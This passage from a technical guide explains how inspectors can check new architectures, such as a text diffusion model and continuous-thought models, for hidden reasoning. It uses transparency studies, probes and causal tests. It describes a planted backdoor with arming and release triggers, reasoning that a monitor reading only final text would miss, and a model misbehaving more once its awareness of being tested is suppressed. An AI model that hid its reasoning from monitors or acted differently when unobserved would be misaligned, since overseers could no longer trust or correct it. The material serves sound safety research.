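7. **Measure the detection rate before claiming that a search found nothing.** Plant the property in a copy of the new model and count how often the tool finds it, including in rare situations. A tool that misses most planted cases can still suggest where to look, but it cannot clear a system.

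8. **Limit the acceptance to what passed.** Record the claim, layers, loops and task lengths for which the tool worked. Repeat the checks after further training or any increase in the number of loops. If no tool passes for one of the model's channels, record that channel as uninspected, even if every other result is clean.

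## A worked example: the transparency study of DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* applies several of these methods to one new architecture. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model that Google built for speed by retraining a version of Gemma 4, a conventional model that writes from left to right. The researchers wanted to know whether the conversion had made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

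The study appeared on 18 June 2026, after the model's release. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) had announced the model on 10 June. The study grew out of an internal sprint on text diffusion, so some of the work may predate the release, and O'Donoghue is an author of both publications. But neither publication presents the findings as a condition of release. Google let anyone download the weights, so it could not have recalled the model if the findings had been bad. The study therefore shows how to inspect a new architecture, but not how a developer would wait for the results before deployment.

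### How DiffusionGemma writes

The model starts from a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together in a series of denoising steps. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum of 48 steps per canvas and an average of about 12. At each step, every position can draw on all the others, including later ones, and the model computes a probability at every position for each of the 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

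The sampler then draws a token for each position and ranks the positions by how certain the model is. It keeps the most certain tokens until their combined uncertainty reaches a set limit, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It selects again at each step, so it can discard a token it kept earlier. The process ends early if the model is nearly certain of the whole canvas and its most likely tokens have not changed since the previous step.

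If the model passed on only the canvas, the random replacements would erase its tentative guesses. It therefore also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position $i$:

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v.$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position, and $e_v$ is the list of numbers that represents $v$ as model input. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, the vector is $0.6\,e_8 + 0.4\,e_9$. A small network transforms this vector before the next step uses it. Someone reading the canvas might see a random word at that position while the vector still contains information about both candidates.

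Once a canvas is finished, the model reads its tokens back in as context and starts the next canvas with new random tokens and blank vectors. Only text passes from one canvas to the next, so a long answer goes through a readable bottleneck every 256 tokens, but what happens within a canvas is an open question.

### Two kinds of transparency

The study distinguishes two kinds of transparency. **Variable transparency** is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's state, such as the tokens and vectors between two steps. **Algorithmic transparency** is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output.

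A model can have the first without the second, since a reader may see an answer change between two drafts without learning why. In a left-to-right model, a token can depend only on earlier tokens, which narrows the possible explanations. In a canvas, any of the other 255 positions might have influenced the answer.

### Depth with and without readable vectors

The researchers calculated opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between readable points, once for each view of the vectors. They used the automatic calculator and a context of 256,000 tokens.

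| Model | Upper bound on depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model Google retrained | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The higher figure comes from counting all 48 steps of a canvas as one hidden computation. It is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. If depth grows in proportion to the number of steps, a typical canvas would have roughly 7 to 10 times Gemma's depth.

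These multiples are approximate because both models are mixtures of experts, and the calculator counts an operation that sorts tokens by expert. The sorting makes the code faster but adds nothing to the true depth. This probably explains why Gemma 4 26B A4B has a higher bound than the 13,750 of Gemma 4 31B, which is larger but has no experts.

The choice between 28.6 and 1.1 therefore depends on whether people can read the vectors, which the calculation cannot determine. Under the stricter rule of Sheffield and colleagues, which depends on how a developer trained the model, the figure remains 28.6 regardless of the result of a readability test.

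### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

The formula builds the vectors from token representations, which is a reason to expect them to be readable. But a blend of 262,000 probabilities could also carry information in thousands of very small ones. To find out whether the model depended on that information, the researchers removed it at every step and position and measured performance on tests of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

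The researchers tried two ways of choosing which tokens to keep. One kept the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the other kept every token with a probability above 0.03, which allows at most 33 tokens. In both cases, they left the kept tokens' probabilities unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if "8" has a probability of 0.6, "9" has 0.3 and thousands of other tokens share the last 0.1, the 0.03 cut-off preserves the probabilities of "8" and "9" but removes any differences among the rest.

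With either cut-off, the model performed as well as the unmodified version. Stricter cut-offs tended to lower its scores. A later Alignment Forum post, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, traces most of that drop to the sampler rather than to the model needing more than a few tokens. Under strict cut-offs, the model often repeated one token until it ran out of room. With up to 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures and a tighter limit on which tokens the sampler keeps, this repetition largely disappeared and the single most likely token was nearly enough.

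This is good evidence that the model does not need a rich hidden channel to solve ordinary benchmark problems, but weaker evidence that it never uses one. If the model used low-probability tokens for something unrelated to getting the answer right, accuracy would not reveal it. An average over benchmarks can also hide a few problems where removing those tokens hurts performance. The kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, so the reduced vectors still carried numerical information as well as words.

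The Alignment Forum post describes a task in which the less likely tokens do matter. The model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it normally answered G and J. At an intermediate step, the experimenters added probability to H at the first position while keeping G the most likely. One step later, the model's top choice for the second letter had changed from J to K, which is three places after H. When they added probability to several letters at once, the matching answers also became more likely, more often than chance would explain. They found no significant effect when they used the same approach on multiplication or absolute values.

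So the model can compute with candidates that a top-1 reading would miss, which is a reason to record more than the top token. This doesn't make the vectors opaque, because in this case an inspector could still read those candidates as letters in the probability table.

### What the remaining tokens were

A short list of tokens is useful to an inspector only if the tokens make sense. The researchers ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They allowed up to four canvases per answer and turned off early stopping, so every canvas went through all 48 steps. They then sorted each token that passed a cut-off into the first category that fitted:

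- It matched the final token at the same position.
- It matched a final token up to ten positions away.
- It resembled the final token at the same position, meaning that it was among that token's 50 nearest neighbours in the Gemma 4 31B embedding matrix.
- It resembled a nearby final token in the same sense.
- It fitted none of these, and the researchers counted it as uninterpretable.

With the 0.03 cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories even at the earliest steps. Most were guesses at the text the model was about to write. The top-8 version left many more tokens unexplained, especially at late steps. By then the model is often almost certain of one token, but the list still includes seven others. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the other seven share less than 0.01, and 87.5% of the list may look uninterpretable.

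Those seven are probably noise, but the study treats them as a concern under the top-8 rule because a token that looks like noise could still convey something. The 0.03 rule addresses this concern more convincingly, since it removes such tokens and the model performs just as well without them.

The categories are broad. A token can match the token at any of 21 positions or any of that token's 50 neighbours, which allows up to about 1,070 different tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. A rare word would seldom match by accident, but a comma or "the" often would. The study lacks a control that compares the tokens with the final text of an unrelated answer, which would show how much of the 85% comes from common words.

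About 10% of the early tokens remained unexplained. Summarizing their findings in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels, McDougall, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) suggest that these tokens may be guesses at a different wording or intermediate results that never reach the final text. An inspector would most want to examine such intermediate results. The researchers also call their argument for readable vectors "not airtight".

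### Comparing monitorability with Gemma

The researchers next gave both models the public part of the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which a monitor reads a model's chain of thought and answer and tries to infer something about the model's behaviour. In most tests, the experimenters add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect its influence on the answer. In others, the monitor has to judge whether the reasoning mentions a theorem that every solution needs, or whether the model lied about a task it could not do.

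DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similarly monitorable on the tests that allowed a comparison. Only six of the twelve did.

| What the monitor looks for | Compared | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| The influence of something added to the prompt | Hints in two sets of science and mathematics questions; coded hints; a user's opinion that someone is in the wrong | Hints in competition mathematics; personal details in a user's stored memories; an opinion that someone is in the right; a story retold as the user's own; a threat to delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge |
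| A necessary step in the reasoning | Theorems in mathematics and in physics | None |
| A lie about the work | None | A chart-reading task with the chart removed |

In the five omitted tests in the first row, at least one of the models reacted too little to the added material for a monitor to detect its influence. The chart task was left out because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. These are sensible reasons, but the omissions include the only test of deliberate underperformance and the only test of lying. The result therefore concerns how well a monitor can follow hints, opinions and theorems, and an inspector can't conclude from it whether a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma concealing something.

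DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma on every test. Earlier work found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this difference should have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor and does not explain its good result. The researchers could not match the lengths because neither model has a setting for reasoning length. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also shows a gap on ordinary benchmarks. Across seven of them, DiffusionGemma averaged 4,001 tokens per answer and Gemma 4 averaged 7,207.

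An answer of 4,001 tokens fills about 16 canvases, and only text passes between them. The monitorability tests also ran over many canvases, so DiffusionGemma may have done well partly because it was working much like a left-to-right model. Nobody has tested whether a monitor does as well when all the reasoning fits into one canvas. That matters for later models with larger canvases, which could do all the reasoning for a complex problem in a single canvas.

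### Later text that corrects earlier text

For algorithmic transparency the study relies on case studies. In one, the researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to state its answer before its reasoning. At the third step the canvas held a roughly equal mixture of one-digit and two-digit answers, with 12 the favourite among the latter. By the fourth step the leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 further down the canvas, and the answer at the top changed to 8, with much higher confidence. (Eight is correct if 400 itself does not count.)

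The technical report has a similar example, $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$, again with the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the problem, found −25 and added a correction, so its bad first guess is visible in the text. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but moved to −15 and then to −25 within five steps. Its final text contains only the right answer followed by tidy reasoning, so a reader needs the drafts to learn that its first answer was wrong.

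The researchers also saw the model settle on a wrong answer before its reasoning had converged and then fail to correct it. This was common when the right answer had a different number of tokens from the wrong one, because the change would have moved every later word.

The mixture of one-digit and two-digit answers is an example of what the researchers call sequence smearing, in which the model holds two versions of a passage at once. An inspector can list the candidates at each position but may not know which belong together. If one position holds "red" or "blue" and the next holds "car" or "sky", the list does not show whether "blue" goes with "car" or "sky". The researchers saw smearing only where the model was unsure about spacing, and found no convincing case in which the two versions differed in meaning.

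*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* describes a possible case of latent reasoning. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the model first drafted a phrase about falling leaves. Over several steps, "All for one and one for all" rose from near-zero probability and replaced it. When the experimenters removed the second phrase's probability early enough, the model did not switch. The second phrase therefore influenced the outcome before it appeared in the most likely text.

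### A digit that never appears in the output

The most important case for monitoring is one where the final text omits a step the calculation needs. The researchers asked for a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the two before it, and told the model to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units place. With the ordinary Fibonacci numbers, the output would run 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. To get 5, the model has to add 2 and 3, but it is not allowed to print the 3.

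DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the task by writing the 3 in an early draft and replacing it with "Gold" only after the following terms had settled. In other runs, "Gold" was the second or third most likely token but never the most likely. According to the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger left-to-right model from 2025, cannot do this task without a chain of thought.

Here the model did intermediate work on the canvas and later overwrote it. The 3 that produced the results appears in the drafts but not in the final text, so a monitor would need to read the drafts to find it. The good monitorability scores came from final text alone, so they do not cover reasoning of this kind.

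The study describes the 3 as causally necessary, but its evidence is the order in which tokens appeared. The arithmetic requires the value 3, but the model could have computed it again inside the network instead of reading it from the canvas. Changing the 3 to a 4 in a draft and checking whether later terms changed would test this, and the researchers list activation patching across denoising steps among their open problems. Until someone does the experiment, the study establishes that the digit was readable, but it is only likely that the model used it.

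### How common these behaviours are

The study's case studies cannot show how often a behaviour occurs. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) provides some figures from 600 generations over six kinds of task. It measured how closely the order in which the sampler first accepted tokens matched their order on the page, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. Mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests scored between 0.43 and 0.60. JSON-formatted data scored −0.04, so the order in which its tokens were accepted had almost no relation to their order on the page.

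In 380 of the 600 generations, the sampler withdrew at least one token it had already accepted. A withdrawal does not necessarily correct a mistake, because the same token may come back. On mathematics, code and open-ended requests, the sampler accepted about 13 to 26 tokens at a time, and the order within each batch cannot be recovered from these records.

Drafts can also reveal when a model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning. The Alignment Forum post measured when the model settled on its answer and, separately, how often the answer changed after parts of the reasoning were replaced with random tokens. On easy problems, the model tended to settle on its answer first and fill in the reasoning afterwards, and replacing parts of the reasoning made little difference. Where the replacements did change the answer, the model had usually settled the reasoning first. A left-to-right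 model that writes its reasoning before its answer provides no such clue, so access to drafts could make a diffusion model easier to monitor in this respect.

A monitor that reads every draft of a 12-step canvas has to process at least 12 times as much text as one that reads only the final version, and more if it also reads the alternatives at each position. The researchers did not build such a monitor or test whether the drafts would improve its results.

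The evidence supports a claim about variable transparency much better than one about algorithmic transparency. Google DeepMind's technical report, published in August, cites the study and Asaria and colleagues for the statement that the self-conditioning vectors preserve the model's algorithmic transparency, but the study does not go that far. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* reports progress on understanding the model's methods but still describes the model as less algorithmically transparent than comparable left-to-right models.

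### Why the result may not carry over

The study does not extend its conclusions to other latent-reasoning designs. DiffusionGemma's architecture forces its vectors to be mixtures of token representations. The vectors that Coconut and CODI feed back don't have this constraint, and truncating a list of token probabilities has no direct equivalent in those designs. An inspector would have to translate those vectors into words, then show that the translation included everything the model used.

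Training also matters, because Google made DiffusionGemma by converting a finished Gemma 4, using less than 10% of that model's training tokens. DiffusionGemma therefore inherited most of what it knows from a model that reasoned in text, and the conversion seems to have preserved much of Gemma 4's internal organisation. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that probes trained on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts largely worked on DiffusionGemma, as did directions for steering its output, even though the two models' activations had drifted far apart in the later layers. The logit lens, however, did not work well on intermediate layers. A diffusion model trained from scratch might have less in common with Gemma's internal representations.

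The study also warns about reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think such training has so far shaped written reasoning less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers scale it up significantly.

DiffusionGemma has had some training of this kind. In its second training stage, Google rewarded good answers while teaching the model to finish in fewer steps, and its outputs became nearly half as long. The vectors were largely readable after that stage, which is mildly reassuring about a modest amount of reinforcement learning. Neither the study nor the technical report repeats the token classification on the checkpoint from before the stage, which would show whether the vectors had become less readable. A developer planning more reinforcement learning could run the classification at several points during training.

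## Probing for a named internal property

The DiffusionGemma researchers studied how much of a model's state people can read. Inspectors often have a narrower concern, such as whether a model reasons towards harmful acts while its answers look harmless. If they can name such a property and collect examples with and without it, they can train a probe to detect it. Probes take little compute to run, and because they do not translate activations into words, inspectors can also try them on latent steps that the logit lens cannot decode.

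### Building a linear probe

Inspectors start with inputs that they have labelled 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. They run the model on each input and record the activations $x$ at a chosen layer and position. A linear probe turns these into a score,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for every number in $x$, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

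$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of input $i$. Confident mistakes cost the most. An input labelled 1 adds about 0.1 to the sum if its score is 0.9, but 2.3 if its score is 0.1.

A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training examples can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so it should be tested on kinds of input absent from that data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, as in killing a person and killing a Python process. Tsatsos used types of prompt left out of training both to choose the layer and to test the probes.

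Inspectors also have to set a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted error rate. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Those weights suit a filter on a product with very heavy traffic. Before deployment, staff can read the flagged transcripts, so inspectors can accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

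The Gemini work also shows that probes can fail badly on unfamiliar input. The simplest linear probe, which averaged its scores over all tokens in the prompt, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.01% of the average. A more elaborate probe averaged over windows of ten tokens and used the highest result. It missed 3% of the long-prompt attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts, but 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Averaging over hundreds of latent steps could similarly cause a probe to miss a brief signal.

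### What else a high score can mean

A probe for harmful requests can respond to vocabulary, just as a probe for test awareness can respond to benchmark format. Tsatsos therefore also trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The probes beat the best of these classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompts with matched vocabulary, but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on a separate set. On that separate set, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting harmful-sounding wording.

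A probe with enough capacity may also memorise its answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Alongside a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, Hewitt and Liang trained a second probe of the same kind on random labels. Each word kept the same random label wherever it appeared. These labels played no part in the model's training, so any success on them comes from the probe. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. With invented figures, a probe that scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and is weaker evidence that the model encodes the property than one that scores 95% and 70%.

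Popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but much less selective, so researchers who judged by accuracy alone could have favoured the wrong layer. On this labelling task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. The control gives each word the same label everywhere, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for the control task only memorises labels. A good control should instead reproduce the shortcut that inspectors suspect.

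*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. In a looped or continuous-thought model, a probe could take the same kind of shortcut by detecting the number of the loop or latent step.

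### Hidden misaligned reasoning in a Coconut-style model

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a model to reason badly in its latent steps while behaving well, then tried to detect the difference. The training data described 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral action. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote two five-step lines of reasoning, one moral and one that considered deception and harm. Ramjee then used Coconut's method to train GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

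Two trigger tokens controlled the model's behaviour. With the arming trigger alone, the model reasoned immorally but acted morally. The release trigger had no effect alone, but when both triggers were present, the model acted immorally. Misaligned latent reasoning can therefore be defined without anyone having to read it: the model is "armed" if adding the release trigger makes its output immoral.

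| Triggers in the prompt | Share of training | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral outputs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | 20% | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release only | 20% | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | 20% | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The test used 1,000 new situations and six latent steps, the number that gave the clearest separation in behaviour. GPT-4o judged the outputs and agreed with known labels about 92% of the time, so the small differences between the first three rows mean little. Someone who saw only the outputs could hardly have told an armed model from an ordinary one.

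For each latent step, Ramjee trained a separate linear probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. The model's actions differ between those two conditions, so a probe might learn to predict the coming action. Ramjee therefore tested the probes on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with no trigger, where the actions are nearly always the same. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50.

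| Latent step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both triggers against release only | 97.2 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Arming only against none | 89.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 |

The AUROC in the harder comparison was 0.951 at the first latent step. In plots of four examples, the armed model's activations began close to those of the model that went on to act immorally, then moved towards those of the ordinary model. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning misconduct early and suppressing it later, and recommends that monitors focus on the early steps.

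The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation, that the probe detects only the arming trigger. This token is present on one side of both comparisons and absent from the other, so a probe that detected nothing else could succeed in both. Such a probe might also do best at the first latent step, before the token's influence fades. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train the model on another token that appears just as often but always goes with moral reasoning, and check whether the probe flags that too. With a model that has several arming triggers, the experimenter could also test the probe on a trigger left out of the probe's training data.

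Ramjee also did not change the latent steps to see whether the immoral actions depended on them. This matters because other Coconut models solve some tasks just as well without their latent steps. The misalignment was planted, and misalignment that arises by itself may leave a fainter trace or no linear trace. The model was tiny, used one architecture, and reasoned only about social situations. The result is still useful to inspectors because it shows that a continuous-thought model can pass a test of its outputs while its activations differ in a way that a very simple tool detects.

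### Detecting reliance on a hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tests for a less dramatic property, reliance on a hint, but compares models that reason in different ways. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. They labelled the model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. All hints were correct. With wrong hints, anyone could have detected reliance just by comparing the answer with the hint, since a model would seldom reach the same wrong answer by itself.

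All four models came from Llama-3.2-1B. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in latent steps. SIM-CoT is a version of CODI with a decoder that turns latent steps into text. Some of the models originally ignored hints, so the researchers trained all four to exploit them. On school mathematics, this training raised CODI's accuracy with a hint from 30.7% to 94.5%.

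Probes on the activations at the answer performed best in most settings, however the model reasoned. In mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning could match them, because when the model relied on a hint, its answer usually contradicted its last calculated step. This happened in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. The written reasoning helped much less in question answering, where the corresponding figures were 26% and 7%, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer.

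The researchers conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to activations than on whether the reasoning is latent. This fits the results on familiar data well, but it fits less well when the same probes are tested on a new dataset, as the table shows. Each cell gives the AUROC on the new dataset, with the change from the familiar dataset in brackets.

| How the model reasons | Mathematics | Question answering |
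|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| In writing | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| In latent steps, CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| In latent steps, SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

In question answering, the performance of the probe on SIM-CoT fell almost to chance. Inspectors can rarely train a probe on the exact situations they worry about, so they should give this column more weight than the scores on familiar data.

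The best place to look also differs from the one in Ramjee's experiment, where the signal was strongest at the first latent step and had nearly disappeared by the sixth. This is probably because relying on a hint changes the answer and so leaves a trace where the model produces the answer, whereas Ramjee trained the armed model to give the same answers as the ordinary one. An inspector looking for concealment would therefore do well to record every latent step as well as the answer.

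### Testing whether the model uses the property

A probe shows only that information can be read from a model's internal states. Even a better probe cannot show that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing them by intervening on the model. They advise against judging a model's safety from probes alone, and against concluding from a low probe score that the model does not encode the property.

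One causal test, amnesic probing, removes from an activation $h$ whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If $h$ is (3, 1) and $w$ is (1, 1), the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves $\tilde h$ = (1, −1), which has no component along $w$. The inspector then lets the model continue from $\tilde h$. If its behaviour changes, and removing random directions does not have the same effect, the model probably uses something along $w$. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Another test, activation patching restricted to the probe's direction, copies only the component along $w$ from a run with the property into a run without it.

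A successful patch can mislead because it may change the model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a known example, in which the patched direction combines a part that tracks the property but has no effect on the output with a part that can affect the output but is normally inactive.

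Anthropic intervened on a named property before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes four directions related to the awareness of being tested, which researchers obtained by subtracting activations for paired prompts. One pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with an AI having a conversation. The researchers suppressed each direction at all layers with a strength of one tenth of the average size of the model's middle-layer activations, about the most they could apply before the outputs began to degrade. For comparison, they suppressed directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

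Suppressing the testing-against-conversation direction made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more often in automated audits. Cooperation with users' misuse and with operators' harmful instructions increased most, while power-seeking and unprompted deception increased less. With the direction suppressed, the model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally does. The other directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

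The rates of several other behaviors stayed near zero: research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, blackmail, sycophancy and helping to mislead a user. Scores on two tests of practical biology also stayed the same, so the researchers found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming on them.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than ordinary tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious and cautious with real users. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations because the intervention removes the suspicion in both cases. Comparing the model's responses to real harmful requests and to test versions of the same requests would provide better evidence.

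The near-zero results are reassuring only if suppression worked, but it worked only partially. The researchers applied an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. They counted a transcript as showing unspoken awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Suppression substantially lowered the share of transcripts counted this way, but the share stayed fairly high even though the model had almost stopped mentioning tests. The counting rule may exaggerate how much awareness remained. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for a hypothetical 2% of tokens, the rule would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness. Inspectors therefore cannot be sure they saw how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

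### Probes or sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. Researchers hoped these features would make better detectors, since a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous text.

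An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features they fitted it well but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data.

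The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts suspiciously well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training, so the autoencoder contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed it. After this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

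Other comparisons also mostly favor linear probes over autoencoder features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used 113 datasets and found that detectors built on autoencoder features did worse on average than plain logistic regression. It also found simpler ways to get many of the same insights into data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the physics model's estimate of direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single autoencoder feature passed the study's checks for that task.

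Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, attribute some of the remaining disagreement to weak baselines. In some studies, autoencoders outperformed probes that read only the last token, but the advantage shrank when researchers let the probes read the whole text. They recommend comparing every autoencoder detector with a supervised probe that is trained on the original activations and given the same information.

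Autoencoders may have one advantage over linear probes in state-space models. *WriteSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder for the memory that these models carry from token to token. Each update to this memory is a matrix of a restricted form. The autoencoder's features have the same form, so researchers can substitute them for an update and see what changes. A linear probe can detect what an update encodes, but its weights lack this form and cannot be substituted. On one substitution test in a Mamba-2 model, the specialised autoencoder scored 82.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary autoencoder. In an RWKV-7 model, which has a related design, both scored near chance.

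Inspectors should start with a linear probe when they can name and label the property they are looking for. Autoencoders are more useful for checking the training data for shortcuts and for causal tests where a probe's direction cannot be used.

### False alarms when the property is rare

Suppose a probe detects 95% of transcripts with a property and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, and the property is present in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 have the property and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 others. The chance that an alarm is true is

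$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%,$$

so about 10 of every 11 alarms are false. Ramjee's best probe had an accuracy of 89.4% on data where half of the cases were armed. If its errors were evenly divided between misses and false alarms, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be true at this base rate.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of alarms true, but the probe misses more real cases. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%, the probe would flag 80 real cases and 100 false ones, so 44% of alarms would be true. It would miss 20 real cases instead of 5. Inspectors can also send doubtful cases to a slower but more accurate check. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read only the prompts on which their probe was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although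 the margins of error were wide. A second check adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the probe.

Before deployment, inspectors often need to know whether the model has the property at all. In the example, the probe would raise 1,094 alarms on a model with the property and 1,000 on a model without it. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, it would raise 1,100 on the model without the property. The number of alarms is therefore informative only if inspectors know the false-alarm rate very precisely for the kind of transcript they are testing. That rate can vary widely. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe raised false alarms on about 1% of ordinary requests and 11% of legitimate security questions. Inspectors have to examine the flagged transcripts by reading them and intervening on the activations.

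### Finding labels for a new architecture

Probing depends on labelled examples, and a new architecture may have no known cases of the property. Planting the property in a copy of the model, as Ramjee did, gives clear labels, but the probe may learn to detect artifacts of the planting, such as a trigger token, instead of the property itself.

Inspectors can do without a trigger by running the model on the same task with and without some influence and labelling the cases where its behaviour changes. The hint experiments worked this way. Inspectors still need a way to provoke the behaviour, and most of the hint-following in those experiments came from extra training.

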